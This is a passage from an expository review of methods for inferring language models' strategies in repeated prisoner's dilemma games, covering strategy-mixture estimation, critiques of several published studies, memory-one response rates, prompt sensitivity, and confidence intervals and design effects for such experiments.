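A researcher can detect the mistake from the moves. If there were two groups with a tremble of 5 per cent, then in runs where the model did not retaliate against the first defection, it would retaliate against the second only about 10 per cent of the time, because those runs would almost certainly belong to the always-cooperate group. The model in the example does so 50 per cent of the time. With the fitted tremble, about a third of the runs would also contain at least one stray D in the other eight rounds, but the model never produces one.

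If the list includes the rule with the even chance, the method identifies it easily. That rule gives every run a probability of 0.25, while the mixture gives about 0.10 on average. Together, 20 typical runs are more than 100 million times as likely under that rule as under the mixture. So the method can handle randomising players, provided the researcher has included the right kind of randomising rule in the list.

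A more basic reason to doubt that a model's runs fall into types is that two runs with the same history give the model the same prompt. It has no other memory of the game, so the probability of a D in the next round is the same in both runs, and no hidden type can distinguish them. A model could still imitate a population of types by staying consistent with its earlier play. For example, if the prompt shows that it didn't retaliate against a defection in round 4, it might not retaliate against the next one either. But that would be a single rule that takes the model's own past moves into account.

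Real groups can arise when the prompts differ, for instance because the experimenter shuffles the labels or the order of the moves, or when the prompt contains something besides the moves, such as the model's earlier reasoning or a conversation with the opponent. A researcher can check for this by estimating the shares separately for each version of the prompt.

SFEM assumes that a player keeps the same strategy in every game used in the estimate. This assumption suits language models better than people, who learn as they play. Bland mentions that the 2011 data he used leave out early rounds. A model that starts every run from the same prompt learns nothing from earlier runs, so a researcher can use all of them.

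### Grim trigger in three early models

The study by Fontana and colleagues was an early application of SFEM to language models. They had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100-round games against opponents that cooperated with a fixed probability in each round. They varied that probability from 0 to 1 and repeated each combination of model and probability 100 times at temperature 0.7. Their list of candidate strategies contained always-cooperate, always-defect, two kinds of random player, tit-for-tat, a tit-for-tat that opens with D, win-stay-lose-shift and the opponent-only version of grim trigger.

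Llama 3's play best matched grim trigger at every level of the opponent's cooperation. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 also best matched grim trigger against hostile opponents, but best matched always-cooperate once the opponent cooperated more than about 60 per cent of the time. No other strategy had a notable score. Fontana and colleagues concluded that the models are at least as cooperative as people, who tend to play always-defect in unfavourable conditions, whereas the models start by cooperating.

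That conclusion depends on clearly distinguishing grim trigger from always-defect, but the two rarely play differently against a random opponent. If the opponent cooperates with probability a, its first defection comes in round 1/(1 − a) on average. Grim trigger cooperates up to and including that round, then defects for the rest of the game. The table gives the average number of rounds, out of 100, in which each strategy cooperates.

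| Opponent's chance of C | Always-defect | Grim trigger | Tit-for-tat | Always-cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 1.4 | 30.7 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.0 | 50.5 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 3.3 | 70.3 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10.0 | 90.1 | 100 |

Against an opponent who cooperates half the time, grim trigger and always-defect prescribe the same move in 98 of 100 rounds. With ε at 0.05, the other two moves still favour grim trigger by 361 to 1 in a single game, so the grim trigger label is very unlikely to be due to chance. It also seems safe to reject tit-for-tat, which would have cooperated about 50 times.

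Those two moves show that the model opens with C and does not defect before the opponent does, but they are weak evidence of a trigger. In half of the games the opponent defects in round 1, so only the model's opening move counts. A model that opened with C and then always defected would also score as grim trigger, because no strategy on the list is closer to that rule. Over 100 games there should be about 100 later rounds in which the opponent had not yet defected, and a researcher could use these to tell the two rules apart. An opponent who cooperated for twenty rounds and then defected once would provide a much better test.

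The grim trigger label also fits GPT-3.5's moves badly. Against opponents who cooperated less than half the time, the model cooperated in 20 to 40 per cent of rounds. A grim trigger player would have cooperated in no more than 2 per cent, so at least 18 in every 100 moves contradict the strategy that supposedly describes the model best. Against an opponent who never defected, GPT-3.5's best match was always-cooperate, but it still defected sometimes. Grim trigger may still have been the nearest strategy on the list, but assuming that GPT-3.5 followed it exactly would predict the model's play poorly.

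The amount of game history in the prompt contributed to the result for Llama 2. Fontana and colleagues first tested different history lengths against an opponent that always defected. Given the whole history, Llama 2 began to defect after five to ten rounds, then drifted back and was cooperating fully from about round 50. Given only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting. The researchers chose the ten-round window because constant defection is the only sensible reply to such an opponent. That is a fair reason, but it means they selected the setting in which Llama 2 punishes without end, which is the defining behavior of grim trigger. With the full history, the same model would have looked very different against hostile opponents. The window made no such difference to Llama 3 or GPT-3.5.

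A short window is also an odd way to test a rule that depends on whether the opponent has ever defected. Against an opponent who cooperates 90 per cent of the time, about a third of ten-round windows contain no defection. In the example prompt that Fontana and colleagues print, the totals of moves and points cover only the rounds in the window, so the model could not infer an earlier defection from them either.

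The researchers repeated the games at temperatures 0.1 and 1.0, with ten games per setting. They left out Llama 2 because they could no longer access it through the service they had used. Cooperation rates at different temperatures were strongly correlated, with coefficients between 0.97 and 1, but GPT-3.5 switched much more abruptly between mostly defecting and mostly cooperating at lower temperatures. These checks compared only cooperation rates, so they do not establish that the strategy scores would have stayed the same.

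In a mixture model, the shares divide up the whole population, and the estimation forces them to add up to one. But in the preprint, Fontana and colleagues write that the scores of all the strategies need not add up to one because SFEM is a mixture approach, so it is unclear what the scores are.

Their description suggests that they ran the estimation on each game separately and then averaged the results. With a single game, the probability of the record is a weighted average of the strategies' likelihoods, which is largest when all the weight is on the largest likelihood. The best-fitting strategy therefore gets a score of 1 and the others get 0. Averaged over 100 games, the scores would be the fractions of games in which each strategy fits best, which also add up to 1. If strategies tie for the best fit, however, every split of the weight between them is equally good, and a program that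 gave each of them a score of 1 would push the total above 1. Ties are certain when the opponent and the model both always cooperate.

Whatever the explanation, the published scores are best read as measures of similarity, as Fontana and colleagues describe them in places. A score of 0.8 for grim trigger does not mean that the model played grim trigger in 80 of 100 runs, so it is not directly comparable with the shares that economists report for people.

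Anwar and Georgalos report that Kasberger and colleagues ran a 2023 experiment with the same generation of models, in which two GPT-3.5 agents played each other. The agents cooperated often, mostly in the manner of always-cooperate or tit-for-tat, and their cooperation hardly changed with the probability that the game would continue. Two players who rarely defect give each other few chances to show which of those strategies they are using, so this result does not contradict the finding of grim trigger against random opponents.

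### People and GPT-5.2 in the same games

Anwar and Georgalos apply SFEM to people and to a much newer model in one experiment. Each of the 234 participants played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas and made 30 decisions in total, or about four per game. After each round, the game had an 80 per cent chance of continuing. Most participants played against GPT-5.2, which had no information about their earlier games. Of these participants, one group could chat with the model before every round, a second only before the first round of each game, and a third not at all. A fourth group played against other people and chatted before every round.

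The researchers estimated the shares with the R package stratEst, allowing a separate tremble for each group. The table gives the shares for the human players and GPT-5.2 as percentages. The "Two-round" column shows the two-round punishment strategy.

| Player | Always-cooperate | Always-defect | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger | Win-stay-lose-shift | Two-round | Tremble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
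| People against GPT-5.2, no chat | 6 | 40 | 9 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 16.5 |
| People against GPT-5.2, chat before each game | 14 | 2 | 8 | 56 | 12 | 8 | 9.0 |
| People against GPT-5.2, chat before each round | 40 | 6 | 0 | 12 | 21 | 21 | 10.0 |
| People against people, chat before each round | 15 | 5 | 40 | 28 | 8 | 5 | 9.2 |
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 0 | 0 | 90 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.2, chat before each game | 5 | 0 | 47 | 43 | 0 | 5 | 2.4 |
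| GPT-5.2, chat before each round | 23 | 0 | 64 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 3.4 |

The most reliable finding is that always-defect nearly disappears once people can talk to the model. Always-defect differs from every other strategy on the list in the first round, so the games contain plenty of evidence about it.

Anwar and Georgalos also conclude that people who chat before every round reciprocate against other people but cooperate unconditionally with the AI. The evidence for this is weaker. The share of tit-for-tat falls from 40 per cent against people to zero against the AI, a drop that chance would rarely produce. But the rise in always-cooperate from 15 to 40 per cent has a p-value of 0.062 and a confidence interval from just below zero to 52 points. Strategies that punish defection also still account for 54 per cent of the total among people facing the AI. The tit-for-tat players may have become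 unconditional cooperators, or the estimation may have spread their share over three other conditional strategies that are hard to tell apart.

Only rounds that follow a defection in the same game can distinguish the cooperative strategies from one another. These make up 46.5 per cent of rounds without chat and 28.5 per cent between people, but only about 16 per cent in the two groups that chatted with GPT-5.2. With about four decisions per game, those two groups average less than one informative round per game. Anwar and Georgalos therefore say the shares describe play consistent with a strategy and do not cleanly identify the rule a person would follow after a defection.

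Their tables also star several shares as significantly different from zero when the estimate and its standard error are both 0.000. These stars are meaningless, because a share of zero cannot differ from zero and the usual standard error formulas are not valid when an estimate is at the edge of its possible range.

The assumption of a constant strategy is doubtful for the group without chat. The proportion of rounds in which both sides cooperated rose from 34 per cent in the first three games to 52 per cent in the last three. GPT-5.2 opened with C in nearly every game from start to finish, so most of the change came from the people. The estimated 40 per cent share for always-defect in this group is an average over people who were still working out how to play against the AI.

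The estimates can be compared with the plans players stated in their chats. Among people who chatted before each game, grim trigger had an estimated share of 56 per cent but accounted for only about 25 per cent of the strategies in their messages. Among people who played each other, tit-for-tat had an estimated share of 40 per cent, but no message stated a tit-for-tat rule. Only about one in five human messages before a game contained any rule, so this is not a fair test of SFEM. Someone who types "let's both pick A" may well intend to retaliate without mentioning it. Still, the messages provide little independent support for the estimated shares.

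GPT-5.2's stated strategies match its moves more closely. In the games with a single chat at the start, tit-for-tat and grim trigger together account for an estimated 90 per cent of its strategies, and the model states a reciprocal or trigger rule in 98 per cent of the relevant messages. Its estimated tremble rate is around 3 per cent in all three groups, far below the rate for people. Some of these mismatches between moves and strategies may not be random, because an imperfect list of candidate strategies also produces them.

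When the players chat before the game, GPT-5.2's estimated share of tit-for-tat drops from 90 to 47 per cent, and its share of grim trigger rises from 8 to 43. The experiment has only one GPT-5.2, so a different mix of models can't explain the change. Anwar and Georgalos attribute it to the histories the model faced, which is plausible because the two strategies can be told apart only against people who defect and then return to cooperation. Against someone who defects in every round, both strategies cooperate in the first round and defect in the rest, and without chat four people in ten were classified as always-defect.

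Another explanation is that the conversation changed the model's rule. With one chat before the game, 10.4 per cent of all messages, human and AI together, stated grim trigger, compared with 0.9 per cent with a chat before every round. GPT-5.2's estimated share of grim trigger was also higher with one chat, at 43 per cent compared with zero. Players who announced grim trigger before a game acted as it prescribes in about 92 per cent of the later rounds. The conversation remains in the model's prompt, so a promise to punish forever could affect its moves several rounds later. To find out which explanation is right, a researcher would have to show GPT-5.2 the same moves with different conversations and compare how often it defects.

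## Measuring how a model responds to each history

Researchers can also study a model's strategy without choosing a list of candidate strategies. They estimate how often the model cooperates in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. These five probabilities describe a memory-one strategy, so the estimates can describe one even if nobody has named it.

Two more memory-one strategies often come up in this research. Forgiver cooperates except after CD, a round in which it cooperated and its opponent defected. It differs from tit-for-tat only after DD and from win-stay-lose-shift only after DC. Generous tit-for-tat cooperates after a small, random share of the opponent's defections, so its probability of cooperating is equally low after CD and DD.

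Even the either-player version of grim trigger fits the five numbers only approximately. Suppose both players are defecting and then both play C by chance in the same round. A true grim trigger player keeps defecting because somebody defected earlier, but a player who follows the five numbers plays C after any round of mutual cooperation, and so starts cooperating again.

### Counting responses in played games

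A researcher can get the numbers by counting moves in games the model has already played. The researcher groups the decisions after the first round by the outcome of the previous round, then divides the number of Cs in each group by the number of decisions in it. Payne and Alloui-Cros did this for seven tournaments, most of which mixed language models with ten classical strategies. Each game had a fixed chance of ending after every round, which the prompt stated. The table gives two of the models' cooperation rates after each outcome, as percentages.

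| Model | Chance of ending | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 10% | 99.2 | 15.5 | 33.3 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 25% | 99.5 | 18.5 | 55.9 | 16.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 75% | 100 | 16.7 | no data | no data |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 99.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 | 8.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25% | 98.1 | 1.7 | 12.8 | 12.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

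Gemini was less forgiving than GPT-4o mini after CD in all three tournaments. Other entries rest on very few observations. When the chance of ending was 75 per cent, GPT-4o mini cooperated 16.7 per cent of the time after CD, and Payne and Alloui-Cros report that it retaliated five times after an opponent exploited it. The model apparently faced this situation only six times and defected in five of them, which contradicts their claim that its strategy collapsed into unconditional cooperation.

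The missing entries show only that no game continued after GPT-4o mini had defected. They would also be missing if it had defected on the first move of a game that ended immediately. Gemini's zero after CC is also weak evidence, because Gemini cooperated in only 2.2 per cent of its moves in that tournament and so almost never reached mutual cooperation. That low cooperation rate is much better evidence that Gemini defects when games are very short.

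This problem is hard to avoid with cooperative models. Suppose a model defects after mutual cooperation 1 per cent of the time and plays 100 ten-round games against tit-for-tat. It will make about eight such defections before the last round, so the researcher gets only about eight observations of what it does next.

Counting also combines histories that the model may treat differently. For example, a model might cooperate 60 per cent of the time after an opponent's first defection and never after a later one. Its measured probability of cooperating after CD would be 30 per cent if half of its CD outcomes involved a first defection and 54 per cent if nine in ten did, although the model follows the same rule in both cases.

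GPT-4o mini's probability of cooperating after CD, where it had cooperated and its opponent had defected, rose from 15.5 per cent to 47.3 per cent when it played mainly against other language models. The chance of the game ending after each round was still 10 per cent. The model may have become more trusting, or its new opponents may have defected in more forgivable circumstances. Pal and colleagues make a similar criticism. The models in these tournaments could read up to 20 rounds of history, so the percentages summarise their behaviour but may not describe the rule behind it.

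A larger tournament used an even coarser measure. Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, matched language models with 240 classical strategies and repeated each pairing 20 times. They define forgiveness as the share of an opponent's defections after which a player cooperates, and retaliation as the share after which it defects. The two add up to one, so they are a single measure that averages the responses after CD and DD. A Forgiver player always defects after CD and always cooperates after DD, so its forgiveness score would depend on how often it had itself defected.

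Singh and colleagues describe the models as nice, provocable and generous, but the main text doesn't report the rates for these traits. They also contradict themselves about how well the models adapt when an opponent changes strategy halfway through. The abstract says the models rival or surpass people, while the list of contributions says they are worse. In the results table, the best model took 3.7 rounds to adapt, compared with 5.4 for people, but only ten people took part.

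### Asking about the same situation many times

Instead of waiting for a rare outcome to occur, a researcher can describe it to a language model in the prompt, ask for the next move and repeat the request many times. This hardly works with people because they remember their earlier answers, while a model that gets each request separately does not. Pal and colleagues describe an early example in which Suzuki and Arita (2024) asked Llama 2 about each possible two-round history fifty times.

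Pal and colleagues applied the method to the five models introduced earlier. Their prompt gives the rules and payoffs, states that the interaction lasts several rounds, and includes both players' moves and earnings from an invented previous round. They asked each model for its move 50 times in each of the five situations, and the table shows how often each model cooperated.

| Model | Opening | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Closest strategy, according to the paper |
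|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 | Win-stay-lose-shift |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Grim trigger |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 | Forgiver |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 | Generous tit-for-tat |

All five models always cooperated after mutual cooperation, and only Llama ever cooperated after being exploited. The models differed mainly in what they did after exploiting the opponent and after mutual defection.

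The counts are more informative than the strategy labels. GPT-5 cooperated 27 times after exploiting its opponent, where Forgiver would have cooperated 50 times and win-stay-lose-shift never. If GPT-5 had cooperated 24 times, win-stay-lose-shift would have been the closer match. Gemini cooperated 21 times after DD, which is closer to grim trigger's zero than to win-stay-lose-shift's 50, but the researchers labelled it win-stay-lose-shift. When they added a 1 per cent chance of ending to the prompt, Gemini still cooperated after DD slightly less than half the time, but they labelled it grim trigger.

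The intermediate counts are also hard to interpret, because Pal and colleagues chose settings meant to make the replies nearly deterministic. They set the temperature to zero for every model except GPT-5, which they ran with high reasoning effort. They also fixed the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random draws, for GPT-5, GPT-4o and Gemini. GPT-5 and Gemini reason before they answer, so a small early difference in their reasoning can still change the move.

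Llama's variation is stranger, because it answered with one letter at temperature zero and with top-p close to zero. Its scores for the two letters may have been so close that rounding differences decided the move, or the service may not have applied the settings. Either way, 28 cooperations out of 50 do not mean that Llama would cooperate 56 per cent of the time at an ordinary temperature. The counts of 0 and 50 could reflect anything from a slight preference for one move to near certainty.

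If the five numbers describe a model's whole strategy, a researcher can calculate how the model would fare against an opponent it has never played. Pal and colleagues used them to test whether each strategy is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no opponent earns more against the strategy than the strategy earns against a copy of itself. In an infinitely long game, all five strategies are equilibria. When the game has a 1 per cent chance of ending after each round, only those of GPT-4o and Llama are.

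Claude's failure is a very narrow one. Against always-defect, Forgiver cooperates in round 1, defects in round 2 after CD, cooperates in round 3 after DD, and so on. The defector earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, which averages 3 points a round, the same as mutual cooperation. But the 5 comes first, so the defector gains slightly from any chance that the game will stop. If that chance is w, its expected total is

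(5 + (1 − w)) ÷ (1 − (1 − w)²) = (6 − w) ÷ (w(2 − w))

With w at 0.01, this is about 301 points, compared with 3/w = 300 for mutual cooperation. The test is exact, but a strategy that fails it may concede almost no points.

### How much the prompt matters

Adding one sentence to the prompt often changed a model's strategy. The original prompt already states that the final reward is the total number of points. When Pal and colleagues added "Maximize your own number of points", Claude switched from Forgiver to always-defect, never playing C in 250 replies. GPT-4o and Gemini also defected in nearly every situation, although after CC, GPT-4o still cooperated in 15 of 50 trials and Gemini in 12. Llama switched to grim trigger. GPT-5 still opened with C every time, but it cooperated after exploiting the opponent in only 16 trials, down from 27.

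A strategy measured this way describes a model under a particular prompt. The instruction "Be a saint" made four models cooperate unconditionally, while Llama still defected every time after being exploited. Even the vague "Play like a pro" reduced Claude's cooperation after DC from 50 to 5.

The models also differed in how much they responded to the rules. In a one-round version of the game, Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated and Gemini did so in 8 of 50 trials, all far less often than in the repeated game. Llama cooperated in all 50. Other prompts gave a chance that the game would end after each round. As that chance rose from 1 to 50 per cent, Claude's results stayed the same, while GPT-5's cooperation after exploiting the opponent fell from 43 to 9, the direction theory predicts.

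But the same number for GPT-5 had been only 27 when the prompt didn't mention any chance of the game ending. It is odd that a 1 per cent chance of stopping would make a model more cooperative. Perhaps the original wording, "several rounds", suggested a fairly short game, whereas a 1 per cent chance implies about a hundred rounds.

### What one round of history hides

A prompt that describes only the previous round cannot show whether the model would also respond to earlier ones. Pal and colleagues tested this by describing the last two rounds. That makes 21 situations: the opening round, four possible histories in round 2 and 16 in later rounds. They again asked each model 50 times in each situation. GPT-5 cooperated this often in the 16 later situations:

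| Two rounds ago | Last round CC | Last round CD | Last round DC | Last round DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CC** | 50 | 0 | 32 | 48 |
| **CD** | 50 | 0 | 25 | 16 |
| **DC** | 46 | 46 | 1 | 42 |
| **DD** | 50 | 2 | 8 | 31 |

With one round of history in the prompt, GPT-5 appeared never to cooperate after being exploited. With two rounds, it cooperated in 46 of the 50 trials where it had exploited the opponent in the first round and been exploited in the second. A sensible explanation is that it treats the opponent's defection as a fair response to its own.

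This situation arose in round 8 of Game B, after the model had defected in round 6 and its tit-for-tat opponent had defected in return in round 7. The one-round numbers give GPT-5 no chance of playing C in round 8, while the two-round numbers give it a 92 per cent chance. The two-round numbers also give a 64 per cent chance of C in round 7 and 100 per cent in rounds 9 and 10, so the chance of C in all four rounds is 59 per cent.

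If GPT-4o made the same slip, a single stray D in round 8, it would defect in rounds 9 and 10 as well, which gives the ending of Game A. This is because it never cooperated after DC when the round before was CC, or after DD when the round before was DC. For GPT-5, the chance of those two further Ds is only about 6 per cent. These calculations treat the counts as probabilities. They also ignore that the two invented games had an announced length, whereas the prompts in this test did not mention one.

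Claude's results changed even more. With one round of history, it cooperated in all 50 trials after exploiting its opponent. With two rounds, it always cooperated after exploiting its opponent if the opponent had exploited it in the round before, and never cooperated after the other three possible outcomes of that earlier round. Forgiver therefore fits Claude's replies to the one-round prompt but poorly describes how it responds to a longer history.

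The two-round test also casts doubt on the grim trigger label for GPT-4o. A grim trigger player never cooperates again once its opponent has defected. But when the opponent had exploited GPT-4o's cooperation in the first round and both players had cooperated in the second, GPT-4o cooperated in 43 of 50 trials. It would hardly ever reach this history in a real game, though, because it would have to cooperate right after being exploited, which it did in none of 50 trials.

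### The ten-round games between models

Pal and colleagues also had the models play each other in games of exactly ten rounds. Each of the 15 possible pairs, including each model with a copy of itself, played only once. The only deviation from full cooperation was GPT-5's defection in the last round. GPT-5 played in five games, one of them against itself, so this result is based on six last-round decisions, all of which were D.

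Both players had cooperated for nine rounds in each of these games, so GPT-5 answered the same prompt six times. No player defected before the final round, so the games don't show how the models respond to a defection.

The last-round defections also show a limit of the five-number description. The five numbers depend only on the previous outcome, so they can't capture a strategy that depends on the round, such as a threshold strategy. GPT-5 had cooperated after CC in all 50 of its one-round trials, but those prompts included neither a round number nor a fixed length.

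### Persistence and reciprocity

The probabilities after CC, CD, DC and DD also make it possible to separate two influences on a model's next move: its own last move and its partner's. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, did this with 10,000 ten-round games between copies of the same model. If p_CD is the probability of cooperating after CD, and so on, with the model's own move first, the calculation is

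reciprocity = (p_CC + p_DC − p_CD − p_DD) ÷ 2

persistence = (p_CC + p_CD − p_DC − p_DD) ÷ 2

Reciprocity is how much more often a model cooperates after its partner cooperated than after its partner defected. Persistence is how much more often it cooperates after it cooperated itself than after it defected. Tit-for-tat has a reciprocity of 1 and a persistence of 0. Always-cooperate and always-defect score 0 on both, and so does win-stay-lose-shift, which responds to whether the two players' last moves matched. Han and colleagues measure that response separately.

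| Model | Reciprocity | Persistence | p_CD − p_DC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3 235B | −0.10 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Persistence was larger than reciprocity for every model, though only slightly for Claude. Qwen was slightly less likely to cooperate after its partner had cooperated.

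The last column illustrates a mistake that Han and colleagues say is common in the literature. Researchers sometimes measure reciprocity by comparing the two outcomes in which the players made different moves, CD and DC. The model's own move also differs between these outcomes, so p_CD − p_DC equals persistence minus reciprocity. Grok cooperates 50 percentage points more often after being exploited than after exploiting its partner, which could be misread as rewarding defectors and punishing cooperators. This gap comes from its tendency to repeat its own moves, and its response to its partner is mildly reciprocal.

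Applying the same formulas to the one-round counts from Pal and colleagues gives very different results. Reciprocity is at least as large as persistence for all five models, and persistence is negative for three of them. GPT-5, for example, scores 0.27 on reciprocity and −0.27 on persistence. The two studies use different models and prompts, but they also use different methods, and counting moves in played games can make a model appear persistent when it is not.

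Han and colleagues instructed some players to be cooperative and others to be selfish, then pooled their moves. If half the players always cooperated and half always defected, each player would be ignoring the history. Yet every move in the pooled data would match the same player's previous move, so the measured persistence would be 1.

This could account for much of Qwen's score. Its cooperation rates under the two instructions differed by about 70 percentage points, and surprisingly, it cooperated more under the selfish one. If it cooperated 80% of the time under one instruction and 10% under the other, regardless of the history, the pooled persistence would be about 0.5. Claude's gap was only about 20 points, which would produce a persistence of about 0.05. That is small, but it is about the same as the amount by which Claude's persistence exceeded its reciprocity.

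Some of the persistence may still be real, since the prompt includes each model's own earlier moves. A researcher could find out how much by calculating the two measures separately for each instruction. A more direct test would give the model two histories that differ only in its own last move.

### Querying the history of a complete game

The most direct way to tell whether a particular defection was stray or systematic is to resend the full prompt from that round many times and count the Ds. For Game A, that is the prompt for round 8.

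Two more prompts would test the rest of the explanation. The researcher would ask for the model's move in round 9, first with the actual history and then with the model's D in round 8 changed to a C. The table shows the move each rule prescribes for each history.

| History in the prompt | Threshold strategy, defecting from round 8 | Grim trigger (either player) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven rounds of CC | D | C |
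| Seven rounds of CC, then DC | D | D |
| Eight rounds of CC | D | C |

Game A includes the second history, where the two rules agree, but not the third, where they differ. If the model usually defects after the second history and cooperates after the first and third, grim trigger with a stray D in round 8 is the better explanation.

Measuring a model's response to every possible history is impractical. A ten-round game has 349,525 histories, including the empty one before round 1, so asking 50 times about each would take more than 17 million requests. Researchers therefore have to choose histories that distinguish between the explanations they care about.

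Some of those histories will contain moves that the model would almost never make. If the prompt includes only the moves and points, a made-up history looks exactly like a real one, so the model's answer shows how it would continue after a stray move. But an uncharacteristic move may also suggest to the model that it should play a different kind of character. If the real game included the model's earlier reasoning or messages to its opponent, the researcher would have to invent those too, and they could change the answer.

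In principle, a researcher could avoid most of the repetition by reading the probability of each letter directly from the model. When the reply is a single letter, one request would give the exact chance of D. Open-weight models allow this, but many commercial services do not return the probabilities. The probabilities would also be of little use for a model that reasons first, because its reasoning has usually settled the move before the final letter. The practical method for such a model is to repeat the request and count how often it chooses D.

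## How many runs a claim needs

If a model plays D in three of 20 attempts at round 8 of Game A, the observed proportion is 15 per cent, but the model's underlying probability of playing D may be quite different.

### The uncertainty of a proportion

A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value about 95 per cent of the time. The textbook method takes the observed proportion p from n replies and adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For three Ds in 20 this gives −1 to 31 per cent, which includes impossible values, and for no Ds at all the interval has no width. The Wilson interval avoids both problems. With z = 1.96, its limits are

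(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For three Ds in 20, z²/n is 0.192, and the calculation becomes

(0.15 + 0.096 ± 1.96 × 0.0937) ÷ 1.192 = 0.05 to 0.36

So the model may defect after this history one time in twenty or more than one time in three.

Even 50 trials can leave a model's preferred move uncertain. GPT-5 cooperated in 27 of 50 trials after exploiting its opponent, but the 95 per cent Wilson interval is 40 to 67 per cent, so the count doesn't establish which move it favours in that position. A model that defects 6 per cent of the time will show no defections in about one in twenty sets of 50 trials. When a model never defects in n trials, 3/n approximates the upper limit on its defection rate, which is 6 per cent for 50 trials. The Wilson limit is slightly higher, at 7 per cent, because it allows only a 2.5 per cent chance of error on that side, rather than 5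 per cent.

Halving the width of an interval requires about four times as many replies. For a rate near one half, a margin of 10 percentage points either way requires about 100 replies, and a margin of 5 requires about 400.

Whether a claim needs that many depends on the alternatives. If the model in Game A defects in round 8 either 5 or 95 per cent of the time, three fresh attempts are enough, because the majority will point to the right answer more than 99 per cent of the time. Comparing two conditions with defection rates p₁ and p₂ usually takes far more. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level, a researcher needs roughly

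n per condition = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

A test with 80 per cent power needs 59 replies per condition to distinguish rates of 10 and 30 per cent, about 200 for 10 and 20 per cent, and about 390 for 45 and 55 per cent. The software library *evalci* (2026) does this kind of calculation for comparisons between language models.

A test with low power can easily miss a large effect. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), an experiment on coding tasks, one change of wording appeared to improve a model's results by 27.6 points. For that model, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of 34.9 points or more, so the researchers treated the result as inconclusive.

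### Why ten rounds are not ten observations

Twenty games of ten rounds contain 200 moves, but using n = 200 in these formulas would usually make the interval too narrow, because moves within a game depend on one another. In Game A, for example, a single stray D causes all three of the grim trigger player's defections.

The design effect measures how much information this costs. If each game has m rounds and the average correlation between two moves in the same game is ρ, then

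design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

For 20 games of ten rounds each, with a correlation of 0.5 between moves in the same game, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 200 moves then carry as much information about the model's average cooperation rate as about 36 independent moves (200 ÷ 5.5). If the correlation were 1, they would carry only as much as 20 independent moves, one per game.

A correlation that high is realistic. For example, a model might play the either-player version of grim trigger against a tit-for-tat opponent, with a 5 per cent chance of a stray D in each round until someone defects. It would cooperate in 76 per cent of rounds on average, with a design effect of about 6.5. Treating the 200 moves as independent would give a margin of error of 6 percentage points either way, but the correct margin is about 15.

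The same check applies to real data. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Ten of these were cooperation games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, and most lasted ten rounds. The table compares how much each model's cooperation rate varied from game to game with the variation expected if the ten moves had been independent.

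| Model | Average cooperation | Standard deviation between games | Expected if moves were independent | Approximate design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 33.6 points | 14.3 points | 5.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | 39.0 points | 15.5 points | 6.3 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 4.2 points | 3.8 points | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 9.9 points | 12.6 points | 0.6 |

The two Claude models have design effects close to the example's. GPT-5 Nano almost always defects, so its earlier moves make little difference. Llama's design effect is below 1 because its moves within a game tended to balance out, which makes them more informative than independent moves. These figures are rough and overstate the role of chance for the Claude models. Affonso pooled several kinds of game and opponents ranging from always-cooperate to always-defect, so some of the variation between games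 came from the opponent.

A claim about one particular round uses only one move per game, so the sample size in the Wilson formula is the number of games. Affonso writes that Claude Opus 4.6 sustains majority cooperation even in the last round, where it cooperated in 56.9 per cent of 72 games. The Wilson interval is 45 to 68 per cent, so the evidence for a majority is weak. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54 per cent of 61 games in round 9 and in none of them in the last round. This drop is a much clearer end effect than most of the models showed in the study by Pal and colleagues.

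*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for correlation within groups of observations. Miller applies them to exam-style tests in which several questions concern the same passage. On one such test, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. The same method suits averages over many rounds of a repeated game, with each game treated as a cluster.

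Another method, the bootstrap, resamples whole games. From 20 recorded games, a computer draws 20 at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result. It does this several thousand times, and the middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval. Drawing whole games preserves the dependence between rounds within each game. The method also works for strategy shares and other results without a simple error formula, but it needs reasonably varied data. If no game contains a D, no resample will either, and the interval will wrongly have zero width.

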